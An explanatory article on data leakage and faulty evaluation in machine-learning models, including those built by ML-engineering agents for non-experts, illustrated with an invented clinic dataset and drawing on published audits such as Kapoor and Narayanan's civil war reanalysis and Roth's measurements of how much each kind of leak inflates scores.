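# Data leakage and evaluation mistakes in models that AI agents build for non-experts

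## How a predictive model is built and tested, with and without an agent

A predictive model is a program that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or what a house will sell for. Machine learning builds such a program by fitting it to past cases whose outcomes are known. To find out how well the model will do on new cases, its builder leaves some past cases out of the fitting, has the model predict their outcomes, and compares the predictions with the actual outcomes.

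That count is easy to get wrong. Information from the held-back cases can reach the model while someone is building it. The builder may try two hundred models and report the best score as if they had tried only one. Sometimes the scoring code has a bug. These mistakes usually make the score too high, and the score alone doesn't reveal them.

Until recently, people who relied on a model's reported accuracy had mostly either written the code or worked with someone who had. Now anyone can give a spreadsheet to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code on its own, and get back a working model with a reported accuracy. Many of these users are non-experts who know the subject and where the data came from but cannot audit the code. Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, interviewed and surveyed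 such people well before agents existed, and found promising uses and several pitfalls. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, suspect that easy tools are part of the problem, because users can get a result without understanding how it was produced.

### An invented clinic

In a made-up example, a clinic manager has a spreadsheet of 10,000 past appointments by 3,000 patients, and asks an agent to predict which future appointments patients will miss, so that staff can phone those patients the day before. Each row is one appointment. The columns hold a patient number, the patient's age, the weekday and hour, how many days ahead the patient booked, and whether the patient came. Another column holds the outcome of a follow-up call, which staff fill in after the appointment. Patients missed 2,000 of the appointments.

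The column to predict, which records whether the patient came, is the *label* or *target*. The columns the model predicts from are *features*. Fitting means adjusting the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels in the rows it has been given as closely as the method allows. Before fitting, somebody has to clean the dates, fill in missing ages (*imputation*), perhaps put the columns on a common scale and decide which ones to keep. The sequence from raw spreadsheet to predictions and a reported score is the *pipeline*.

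### Why the score has to come from unseen rows

A program could store all 10,000 rows and look up the answers. It would score 100% on those rows but could not predict the outcome of tomorrow's appointments. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of a popular Python machine learning library, uses this extreme case to explain *overfitting*, where a model does well on the rows it was trained on and badly on others. Real models rarely memorise everything, but any flexible model will fit some quirks of its training rows that do not recur in new data.

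The model is therefore tested on a *test set*, rows that play no part in building it. If these rows resemble the cases the model will meet in use, and nothing about them has influenced the model, then the share it gets right is a fair estimate of the share it will get right later. Like an opinion poll, this estimate has sampling error. With 2,000 independent test rows and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000, or about 0.9 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually be within two points of the true one. A larger test set reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the estimate if the rows are unrepresentative or have influenced the model.

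Builders need a third set of rows because in practice they compare many models, changing the method or its settings each time. If they compared the models on the test set, they would be using those rows to choose a model, and the rows could no longer give an independent estimate of its performance. Builders therefore fit each model on the *training set*, choose between the models on the *validation set*, and use the test set only to estimate the performance of the one they chose. The clinic might use 6,000 rows for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

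This uses up a lot of data, and the result depends on which rows happened to land where. *Cross-validation* is the standard remedy. In its basic k-fold form, with k equal to five, it would go like this for the clinic:

1. Set 2,000 rows aside as the test set and leave them alone.
2. Divide the other 8,000 into five *folds* of 1,600.
3. Fit a model on four folds (6,400 rows) and score it on the fifth.
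4. Repeat until each fold has served once as the validation set, then average the five scores.

In the manual's example, which uses measurements of 150 iris flowers, the five scores run from 0.96 to 1.0 and average 0.98. A single split could have given either end of that range. The average makes a separate validation set unnecessary, but the final estimate still requires a test set.

Random folds can overstate how well the model would do on new patients, because the clinic's 3,000 patients average more than three appointments each. If every patient has three or four, and the agent puts a random fifth of the rows in the test set, about 97% of the test rows belong to patients who also have rows in the training set. A flexible model can predict those rows well by identifying the patient. Scikit-learn offers grouped cross-validation, which keeps all of a patient's rows in the same fold, so that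 every validation score comes from patients who are new to the model.

### Accuracy and AUC

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are right. It is easy to understand but can be nearly worthless when one outcome is far more common than the other. At this clinic, a model that predicts that every patient will come is 80% accurate, but it never identifies a patient for staff to phone. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists reporting accuracy in such cases among the recurring errors in published research.

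*AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem. Most models can output a risk score for each row as well as a yes or no. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen missed appointment has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen kept one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and a random one gives about 0.5. The model that expects everybody to come gives every row the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

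Neither accuracy nor AUC protects against a faulty test. Suppose the clinic's staff write "rebooked" or "no answer" in the follow-up column for patients who missed their appointments, and leave it blank for the rest. A model that uses that column would score close to 1.0 on both measures on the test rows, but the column is empty on the morning before a real appointment, when the prediction is needed.

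### What data leakage is

*Data leakage* means building or scoring a model with information that will not be available when it makes real predictions. The follow-up column is an example. In an older, much-cited wording from *Leakage in data mining* (2012), leakage is information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Apicella and colleagues point out that there is no agreed formal definition, and authors differ on what counts. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, also include a test set that misrepresents the cases of interest, such as one that leaves out the patients who are hardest to diagnose. Others would probably call that sampling bias.

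What counts as leakage also depends on what the model is for. If the clinic wants predictions for first-time patients, having the same patient in both training and test data is leakage. If it only wants predictions for returning patients, the model can train on their earlier appointments, because staff will have those records when they use it. They won't have records of later appointments, so splitting the data by date would be a better test than splitting it at random. More generally, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that dependence between training and test rows is harmless if the same dependence will hold in the population that the claim is about.

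Leakage can occur even when no column looks suspicious. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, another chapter of the same manual, demonstrates this with 200 rows, 10,000 columns of random numbers, and labels assigned at random. A properly tested model cannot beat 50% on this data except by luck. The faulty code uses all 200 rows to pick the 25 columns most closely associated with the label before splitting the data into training and test sets. The model then scores 76% on the test rows. With 10,000 random columns, some are bound to correlate with the labels by chance, and using all the rows selects columns that do so in the test rows too. The correct version splits the data first, selects columns using only the training rows, and scores 50%.

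The two versions contain nearly the same lines in a different order. Someone who sees only the output, 0.76, has no reason to doubt it.

Data leakage is easily confused with two other problems. In the news, a data leak usually means that confidential records have reached outsiders. That is a privacy problem, whereas data leakage in machine learning can happen on a computer with no network connection. The other problem, *benchmark contamination*, means that a language model's training data includes a benchmark's questions, answers or published solutions. It concerns the language model that writes the code, while data leakage concerns the predictive model that the code builds. OpenAI researchers saw a sign of contamination when they gave an early version of GPT-4 the first few rows of a well-known practice dataset about *Titanic* passengers, and the model reproduced several more. The clinic's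 private spreadsheet is presumably in nobody's training data, so the manager needs to worry about leakage but not contamination.

### AutoML and agents

Software that searches for a good model without a human at each step is older than language models. This software, called *AutoML*, searches a fixed set of preprocessing steps, models and settings. H2O AutoML, a leading example, includes six families of algorithms. It draws settings at random from a predefined grid, combines the best models into ensembles, and ranks all the models, using cross-validation by default. The user supplies a table and names the target column. Every user runs the same splitting and scoring code, written by the developers.

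An *ML-engineering agent* has no menu. It is a language model that writes the pipeline as code, runs it, reads the result and revises, with little or no human help. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe an influential early design and state the task as an optimisation problem: among all possible scripts s, find the one that maximises h(s), where h is a measure such as accuracy on the validation data. Their system goes about it as follows:

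1. The language model gets the task description and a short preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names.
2. It drafts several different scripts, each with a brief plan.
3. The system runs each script and records its validation score, or the error message if it crashes.
4. A fixed rule picks what to do next. A crashed script goes back for debugging, up to a limit on attempts. Otherwise the language model makes one change to the best script so far, such as adding a new preprocessing step.
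5. When time runs out, the system returns the script with the highest validation score.

This freedom improves results. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE beat an average of 51% of human entrants in 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data in early 2024, compared with 35% for H2O AutoML. The size of the gap means little because H2O had only ten minutes per search and AIDE's developers ran the comparison, but later agents have performed much better than AIDE.

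Agents that build models have also become simpler to run. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) dropped the outer search program and gave the language model a single long session in which it could read and write files and run commands. With the same language model, time and hardware, this setup matched or beat four elaborate open-source systems for every frontier model they tried. A clinic manager with an ordinary coding agent may therefore have nearly as much modelling skill available as those systems provide. As in AIDE, the final submission is the one for which the agent reported the best validation score.

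The agent usually writes the code behind that score too. AIDE generates the split between training and validation rows, so a mistake in the split affects every comparison that follows. Some designers keep part of the scoring outside the agent's control. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) keep the validation labels on a separate grading service outside the agent's workspace to prevent leakage and self-grading. Checks on the intermediate steps are rarer. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 agent-based systems and found that the developers judged all of them by the final task score. None systematically measured whether the individual decisions along the way were sound.

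The usual benchmark for these agents is MLE-bench (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. An agent normally has 24 hours per competition to submit a file of predictions, and it never sees its test score. It is rated by the share of attempts that would have won a medal against the human entrants. The best agent reached 16.9% in 2024. By November 2026, Chen and colleagues had reached 70.7% in the standard 24 hours and 76.0% in 48.

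In those competitions, someone else has cleaned the data, chosen the metric and withheld the test labels. At the clinic, the agent has the whole spreadsheet, including the labels, and probably sets aside its own test rows. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that deciding whether a column belongs among the features requires knowledge of the field. The manager could quickly decide this for the follow-up column if something in the agent's reply raised the question.

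## Kinds of leakage and what audits of published research found

The clinic's follow-up column and the selection of random columns before splitting the data are both leakage, but a manager could spot the first without reading any code, and a programmer could spot the second without knowing anything about clinics. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three groups and eight types, shown here with examples from the clinic.

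| Group | Type | How it could happen at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | The agent fits a model to all 10,000 rows and reports its accuracy on the same rows. |
| | Preprocessing on training and test data together | The agent copies missed appointments to balance the two outcomes, then splits the rows. |
| | Feature selection on training and test data together | The agent keeps the columns that best predict missed appointments across all 10,000 rows, then splits them. |
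| | Duplicates | The manager pastes together two exports with overlapping dates, so some appointments appear in both sets. |
| Illegitimate features | (no subtypes) | The model uses the follow-up column. |
| Test set does not match the cases of interest | Temporal leakage | After a random split, the model trains on November's appointments and predicts March's. |
| | Non-independence | The same patients appear in both sets, although the clinic wants predictions for new patients. |
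| | Sampling bias | The agent drops incomplete rows before testing, and most of those belong to patients who rarely attend. |

The types also differ in how much harm they do, as *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found in experiments on 2,047 datasets.

*Oversampling*, or copying rows of the rarer outcome, can leak most of that outcome's test rows into the training set if it is done before the split. Patients missed only 2,000 of the clinic's 10,000 appointments, so an agent might add three copies of each missed one to get 8,000 of each outcome. If it then puts a random fifth of the rows in the test set, over 99% of the missed appointments there have an identical copy in the training set. A model that memorises its training rows will get nearly all of those test appointments right. Splitting first and copying only training rows avoids this.

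Kapoor and Narayanan treat illegitimate features as a single category because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem. They cite a study that predicted hypertension from features that included the use of anti-hypertensive drugs. A doctor assessing a new patient would not have that information, and if the patient were already taking the drugs, there would be little left to predict.

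The last group depends on what the builder claims the model can do. Suppose a patient starts a night job in June and misses most appointments from then on. A random split can put the patient's July rows in the training set and the June rows in the test set, so the model uses what happened in July to predict the missed appointments in June. Nobody forecasting in June would have had the July rows, so the test set should contain nothing older than the training data.

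Non-independence can be hard to rule out because the builder may not know which rows are related. Even if each patient's rows are kept together, two siblings who depend on the same parent for a lift could be divided between the training and test sets, and the spreadsheet has no column for households. Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar example from biology, where proteins from the same family can end up in both sets.

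Sampling bias counts as leakage only when a model's score is claimed to hold for a population that the test data don't represent. If the manager gives the model to a clinic in another town and it does badly there, Kapoor and Narayanan would call that a failure to generalise. They would call it leakage only if the manager had claimed that the original score also held for other clinics.

Some of the eight types are similar enough to share a name. *Preprocessing leakage* occurs when a step such as scaling, imputation or feature selection uses data that include the test rows. *Overlap leakage* occurs when the same or closely related cases appear in both training and test data, so it covers duplicates and non-independence. *Target leakage* occurs when an input column records the outcome or follows from it.

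### The survey of 17 fields

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the taxonomy from a survey of articles in which researchers had documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. Some of these articles review dozens of papers, while others comment on a single one. The 2023 journal version of the survey covers 22 articles from 17 fields. All 22 report leakage, and together they identify 294 affected papers.

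Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the preprint of the same study, had counted 329 papers from only 20 articles. The total fell even though the survey had grown. The project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists a count for each article, and these account for the difference:

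- The preprint counted all 62 papers in a review of COVID-19 imaging. The website counts 16.
- It counted all 30 papers in a review of computer security. The website counts 22.
- Two neuroimaging articles that were not in the preprint add 19 papers.

That gives 329 − 46 − 8 + 19 = 294. Presumably the earlier counts included papers with faults other than leakage.

The website's table, last updated in May 2024, lists 41 articles from 30 fields, which together report 648 affected papers. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of them. Fourteen of the 41 articles report papers with no test set, the most basic error in the taxonomy. In the oldest article, a 2001 review of research on family relations, all 15 papers had this error.

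These totals don't show how common leakage is across published research. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound and don't present the papers as a coherent sample. They could not search systematically because fields use different names for the same errors. Most of the reviewers they drew on had read only the papers, not the code, and would have missed some errors.

There is probably also a bias in the other direction, since people tend to review a field's errors after noticing some. Twenty of the articles on the website give both the number of papers examined and the number affected, and the affected share ranges from 15% to 100%. Pooling them gives 560 affected papers out of 1,014, or 55%, but it is hard to say what population that percentage describes.

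A leaky test also doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong. According to Princeton University's site, the evidence may fall short of the accepted standard, or the claim may hold in fewer circumstances than the paper stated. To find out, someone has to correct the error and rerun the analysis.

### Rerunning the civil war studies

Kapoor and Narayanan did this for research that predicts civil war from facts about a country, such as its GDP, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. Political scientists had long used *logistic regression*, which gives each feature one weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability. They had designed these models to explain past wars and gave little thought to forecasting.

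Newer papers used more complex methods, such as *random forests* and *AdaBoost*. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, while AdaBoost builds a series of small models, each trained with more weight on the cases the earlier ones got wrong. Several papers reported that such methods far outperformed logistic regression, and some reported near-perfect scores.

Kapoor and Narayanan began with 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and tested the predictions on separate data, and 12 of the 15 came with complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan read and reran the code and found leakage in four of the 12. These four were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, and all four appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

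The most instructive error is in a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. Their test set was nearly empty. More than 95% of its values were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no values at all. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the other columns, but they ran it on the training and test rows together and let it use the column that recorded war or peace. The labels then leaked as follows:

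1. From the training rows, the program worked out how each feature differed between war and peace.
2. In each test row, it used the label to fill the gaps with values typical of that label.
3. The random forest trained on rows with gaps filled in a similar way, and learned which values went with which label.
4. When it met those values in the test rows, it could recover the labels.

One important feature was the share of agricultural exports in GDP. Its values for war and peace overlapped considerably in the original training data, but Kapoor and Narayanan found no overlap among the values the program had filled in.

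The leak helped the random forest more than it helped logistic regression. The filled-in values for peace sat in a narrow band, and a random forest can learn that values inside a band mean peace, whereas logistic regression can learn only that the risk rises or falls as the value increases.

Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the same kind of error in a simulation with 2,000 rows and a single informative feature. They deleted between 0 and 95% of the feature's values at random, then filled the gaps with the same program. The more values they deleted, the higher the accuracy on the test rows. Deleting values cannot make an outcome easier to predict, so the extra accuracy must have come from the labels.

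Two later papers, by Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019), had the same problem. Both reused a training dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had published after filling in the missing values, about 17% of the total. The filled-in values carried information about the labels, however carefully the later researchers divided the rows.

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) had target leakage instead. They predicted whether a country was at war in a given year, and their features included three other datasets' counts of civil wars in progress. The features also included columns such as the estimated duration of a war, which has a value only if a war began that year. The clinic's follow-up column gives away the answer in a similar way.

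The table compares the complex models with the best logistic regression in each paper. The scores with leakage are the ones Kapoor and Narayanan got when they reran the original analysis. All scores are AUC, except those for Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, which are accuracy.

| Paper | Complex model | Complex model, with leakage | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, with leakage | Logistic regression, corrected |
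|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Random forest | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AdaBoost | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | AdaBoost | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, logistic regression outperformed both random forests. On Wang's data, AdaBoost still scored 0.01 higher than logistic regression, but only under cross-validation, which mixes years across the training and test sets. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on the rest, AdaBoost scored 0.77 and the best logistic regression scored 0.80.

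The corrected 97.4% for Kaufman, Kraft and Sen is slightly below the 97.5% achieved by predicting for each country whatever happened the year before. That rule works well because wars tend to last for years. The original paper compared its models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. A weak comparison like this can make a model look useful even when nothing has leaked. The clinic manager could ask whether the model does any better than phoning everyone who missed their last appointment.

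I would trust the comparison between methods more than the corrected scores themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan had to switch to a different imputation program for Muchlinski and colleagues' data because so many columns were empty, and they don't defend testing on data that are 95% missing. They also warn that the corrected scores for Colaresi and Mahmood and for Wang may be upper bounds, because filling gaps across a whole batch of test rows uses information that a forecaster handling one case at a time would lack. Imputation matters much less for Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, whose dataset had only 0.6% of its values missing.

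This literature had weaknesses besides leakage. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or range of uncertainty. One of them, by Blair and Sambanis (2020), reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan put the 95% confidence interval at 0.66 to 0.95, and found that the model was not significantly better than the alternatives in the paper.

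### Why peer review missed the errors

According to the Kapoor and Narayanan preprint, nobody could have caught the errors in any of the four papers just by reading them. Muchlinski and colleagues, for instance, did not report that 95% of their test values were missing. Journals often don't require authors to show reviewers their code or data. Even when reviewers do get the code, few have the time to run it and look for faults.

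Two teams published critiques of the Muchlinski paper in 2019, but they did not identify the leak either. Muchlinski and colleagues replied with revised code that still contained it. One of the critics was Wang, whose own comparison used the leaky dataset.

Reusing the dataset made the error harder to find. A reviewer could have checked every line of Wang's code without seeing it, because the fault was in a file that Muchlinski and colleagues had prepared. In 777 rows, the original data had no entry for whether a war began, but the prepared file had "peace". Muchlinski and colleagues had not shared the code that filled in these entries, and Kapoor and Narayanan could not establish why it chose "peace". An agent that receives an already cleaned spreadsheet has a similar problem, because checking its own code will not reveal how the data was changed earlier.

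Experienced researchers also make these mistakes. Narayanan writes on Princeton University's site that he has had several such failures in his own applied work and expects more. He and Kapoor suspect that leakage is widespread because reporting standards don't cover it, and they propose a 21-question form to address this.

### Audits of defined samples

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 start with a defined set of papers, so a leakage rate can be calculated for that set. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) examined 95 papers collected from recent reviews and surveys. These papers try to detect schizophrenia from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers often cut each person's recording into segments of a few seconds and treat every segment as a separate row of data.

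In 41 of the papers, segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test data. In 34, the researchers selected features using all the data. Fourteen papers made both mistakes, so 61 of the 95, or nearly two thirds, made at least one. Some of the others described their methods too vaguely to judge. The median best reported accuracy was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without, although the studies may have differed in other ways too. None of the recent systematic reviews of this research had considered leakage.

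Target leakage is common in hospital research. Hospitals use diagnosis codes for billing and finalise them only after a patient leaves, so the final codes aren't available during the stay. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, a public database of hospital records, starting with those that had the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same hospital stay, such as death, 37 (40%) used the diagnosis codes from that stay, even though the database's documentation warns against it.

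Ramadan and colleagues tested how much diagnosis codes reveal about the outcome by using them alone to predict death in hospital, with records of 422,534 admissions. Their models reached an AUC of about 0.97, higher than published models that used many more kinds of information. The codes for brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care were among the strongest predictors.

Other codes were less obvious sources of leakage. One model relied heavily on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps because staff record such minor problems when a patient is stable. Even a flag that marks a diagnosis as present on admission doesn't rule out leakage, because staff assign the flag after the coding.

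The audit measured how often studies used these codes (40%), but not how much each study's score depended on them. Doctors would have known about some of the conditions, such as diabetes, when the patient arrived. The sample also covers only MIMIC. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that private hospital datasets, which have less documentation, are at least as prone to the problem, but they have no data on this.

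Leakage in individual studies can also affect analyses that combine them. In 2024, Long and colleagues pooled studies that predicted whether treatment for depression would work. They found that models using brain MRI predicted better than models using clinical information, with log diagnostic odds ratios of 2.53 and 1.62. With MRI, the odds of a positive prediction were about 13 times as high for patients with the outcome as for those without it, compared with about five times as high with clinical information.

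van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, went back to the underlying studies. They found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of the MRI studies, according to Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*. Pooling reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that pushes many of the studies in the same direction, so the apparent advantage of MRI is in doubt.

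Two reviews of brain imaging studies applied different tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for credible performance reporting. Meeting all three is a stricter test than being free of leakage, since a study could fail one without any leakage. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rated 85 of 91 studies (93%) as having a low risk of leakage.

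Practice may have improved, and nearly all of the 91 studies explicitly described their training, validation and test sets. But the reviewers rated the risk of leakage based on those descriptions, and they acknowledge that differences in preprocessing and feature extraction could allow less obvious leaks. Muchlinski and colleagues also had a separate test set, and a reviewer working from their description might well have rated the paper low risk.

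## How much each kind of leakage inflates a score

Auditors can count the papers with leakage, but they can seldom determine how much of each score came from the leak. Measuring that requires running the same analysis twice on the same data, once with the leak and once without.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Simon Roth measured how much each kind of leakage inflates a score, using 2,047 public datasets, most of them from the online repository OpenML. Each dataset is used to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will come to an appointment. The datasets have a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features.

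### One dataset, two runs

For each dataset, Roth ran a correct five-fold cross-validation, then repeated it with the same folds and random seed but one deliberate mistake. Roth measured inflation as the AUC with the mistake minus the AUC without it, averaged over all the datasets. Most of the experiments used logistic regression and random forests.

Scores can differ slightly without any leak. A random forest depends on random numbers, so changing the seed (the number that starts the random number generator) gives a slightly different forest. When Roth changed only the seed in a correct pipeline, the forests' AUC had a median standard deviation of 0.0027. In about one comparison in ten, the new seed reversed which algorithm scored higher. Roth therefore treats any change below 0.003 as possible noise. An average over 2,047 datasets can reveal smaller effects, but on a single dataset they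 would be indistinguishable from chance.

The table ranks the mistakes by average inflation.

| Mistake | Roth's class | Average change in AUC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rows of the rarer outcome before splitting (samples of 2,000 rows) | Memorisation | +0.069 | 206 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | Selection | +0.045 | 2,047 |
| Reporting the best of 10 models on the test data | Selection | +0.040 | 2,047 |
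| Splitting time-ordered rows at random | Boundary | +0.023 | 14 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome over all rows | Selection | +0.021 | 1,208 |
| Putting copies of 10% of the test rows in the training data | Memorisation | +0.013 to +0.026 | up to 2,047 |
| Choosing features on all rows, with more than one feature per 10 rows | Selection | +0.018 | 49 |
| Picking an algorithm on the test data | Selection | +0.013 | 2,047 |
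| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | Selection | +0.008 | 2,047 |
| Choosing features on all rows, in tables of ordinary shape | Selection | +0.001 | 72 |
| Scaling on all rows | Estimation | 0.000 | 2,047 |
| Scaling, encoding and condensing the features on all rows | Estimation | −0.007 | 2,047 |

*Estimation* leakage comes from steps that compute a statistic, such as an average, over all the rows without using the labels. *Selection* leakage happens when the test labels influence a choice or a feature. *Memorisation* leakage requires copies of rows, and *boundary* leakage comes from a split that doesn't match how people will use the model.

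Part of the 0.040 gap from picking the best of ten models reflects a better model, because the clean run used one model picked at random. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gap at the median dataset size. At 100,000 rows the gap was still 0.035, but nearly all of it was a real difference between models. For seeds, a second experiment with random forests found an inflation of only 0.016 for the best of ten, and Roth does not explain why the first seed experiment gave 0.045.

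Duplicates inflate some models' scores more than others. A decision tree with no limit on its size can fit every training row exactly, so it will get the copied rows right. Logistic regression has only one weight per feature, so it cannot store individual rows. The difference in inflation between the two models grew from 0.011 when 5% of the rows had copies to 0.064 when 30% did.

Oversampling before the split inflated scores the most on small datasets, adding 0.247 to the AUC at 50 rows. Roth's descriptions conflict on whether the copied rows could reach the test folds, but an effect that large is hard to explain if they couldn't.

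Roth also put four mistakes into one pipeline, and the median inflation was only 3% of the sum of their separate effects. Roth's explanation is that selection sets a ceiling and the other leaks add little to it, but then the total should be about as large as the effect of selection alone, and it was far smaller. The result is weak evidence that leaks offset each other.

Target leakage is missing from the table because Roth didn't test it. Its effect has no typical size because it depends on how completely the leaking column reveals the outcome. Splitting the data carefully doesn't prevent it. Ramadan and colleagues tested on later admissions than they trained on and excluded training patients from the test set, but the diagnosis codes still predicted death with an AUC of about 0.97.

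Roth planted these leaks in clean benchmark tables, so leaks that arise naturally could have larger or smaller effects. Roth also develops software meant to prevent such mistakes, used Claude as a principal tool for the analysis, and had not released the raw results by May 2026. However, the effects recurred in the half of the datasets that Roth had set aside to confirm them.

Another of Roth's experiments, which isn't about leakage, tested the kind of 95% confidence interval an agent may report with a cross-validated AUC. Roth computed these intervals in the usual way from five folds, and only 55% of them contained the AUC measured on a separate half of the data. The usual formula treats the folds as independent, but any two of the five models share three quarters of their training rows. The separate half also has its own sampling error, which probably accounts for some of the shortfall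 from 95%.

### Why scaling on all the rows hardly matters

Scaling the data before splitting it had an average effect of 0.000, which is surprising because manuals and textbooks warn against it. The clinic example helps explain why. Suppose the time between booking and appointment has a standard deviation of 10 days. If the rows are independent, the average over the 8,000 training rows will typically differ from the average over all 10,000 by about 0.05 days. Using the overall average instead of the training average shifts every value in the training and test rows by the same tiny amount, and calculating it doesn't involve the labels. Scaling doesn't affect a random forest anyway, because the model only uses whether a value is above or below a threshold, and scaling doesn't change the order of the values.

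Roth reports nine conditions of this kind, including outlier removal and sorting values into bins. Eight changed the AUC by 0.001 or less, and the ninth, which combined several steps, lowered it slightly. In theory, the bias is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of rows, so it shrinks as rows are added. Scaling added only 0.005 to the AUC at 50 rows, and 0.002 or less at 200 rows or more.

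The result holds only if the step ignores the labels. Suppose the agent replaces each patient number with the share of that patient's appointments that they missed. For a patient with a single appointment, that share is 0 or 1, which is the label itself. Computing it on all the rows before splitting gives the model some of the test labels. This is *target encoding*, which added 0.021 on average in Roth's experiments. In code it can look much like scaling, because both compute a summary of a column and use it to transform the column.

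It also matters that most of Roth's datasets have far more rows than features. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, studied the opposite case. In one simulation with 100 features and 20 to 60 training rows, they kept the 10 features that varied most across all the rows, including the validation rows, and fitted a linear regression. The validation error was higher than the error on new data, so the leak made the model look worse than it was. Choosing features this way favours those that happen to have extreme values in the validation rows, which makes those rows harder to predict. With other data and preprocessing steps, the leak can make the model look better than it is.

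Moscovich and Rosset wrote their paper partly in response to *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. The book says that filtering features by variance before cross-validation is fair because it "does not involve the class labels". Label-free preprocessing before cross-validation is common. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers with cross-validated models in 18 months of the journal *Science*, and seven had first done some on the whole dataset.

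None of Roth's experiments tests imputation on its own, so they don't show that filling in missing values before splitting the data is harmless. The imputation in Muchlinski and colleagues' civil war study also used the labels, so it is more like target encoding than scaling.

### Finding a pattern in random numbers

The same textbook has the best-known demonstration of what happens when a step does use the labels. It resembles scikit-learn's example with random columns, but it uses cross-validation instead of a single split. There are 50 people, half of them in each of two classes, and 5,000 columns of random numbers. The faulty analysis goes as follows:

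1. Using all 50 people, find the 100 columns that correlate most strongly with the class.
2. Discard the other 4,900.
3. Cross-validate a model on the remaining 100. The model gives each held-out person the class of the most similar person in the training folds.

The average error over 50 repetitions was 3%, although the true error is 50%.

With only 50 people, a column of random numbers will often correlate with the class by chance. The correlations average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so among 5,000 columns, the 100 strongest correlations will be above about 0.33 or below about -0.33. Each of these 100 columns separates the two classes only a little, but together they separate them so well that a person's nearest neighbour nearly always belongs to the same class.

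Cross-validation doesn't catch this because it starts after the columns have been chosen. The model is fitted without the people in the held-out fold, but their data has already influenced which columns it uses. The accidental correlations therefore hold in that fold too. They would not hold for a fifty-first person, whose data had no influence on the choice.

Stanford's lecture notes *K-fold cross-validation* describe a version with 200 people that keeps the 20 strongest of 1,000 columns, and they also report an error of 3%. That figure probably belongs to the book's version. The notes' version has four times as many people, so accidental correlations are half as strong, and a rough calculation puts the error at 20 to 25%, which would still be far too low.

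The correct order, in the same notes, puts the choice of columns inside the cross-validation:

1. Divide the people into ten folds.
2. Set one fold aside and choose the columns using only the other nine.
3. Fit the model on those nine folds with the chosen columns.
4. Measure its error on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat for every fold, choosing the columns afresh each time, and average the ten errors.

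This gives an error close to 50%. Each round may pick different columns, so the average error describes the whole procedure, including column selection, rather than one fixed list of columns. Moscovich and Rosset recommend the same order for every step that learns from the data. scikit-learn can enforce this order if the programmer combines the steps and the model into one object before cross-validating.

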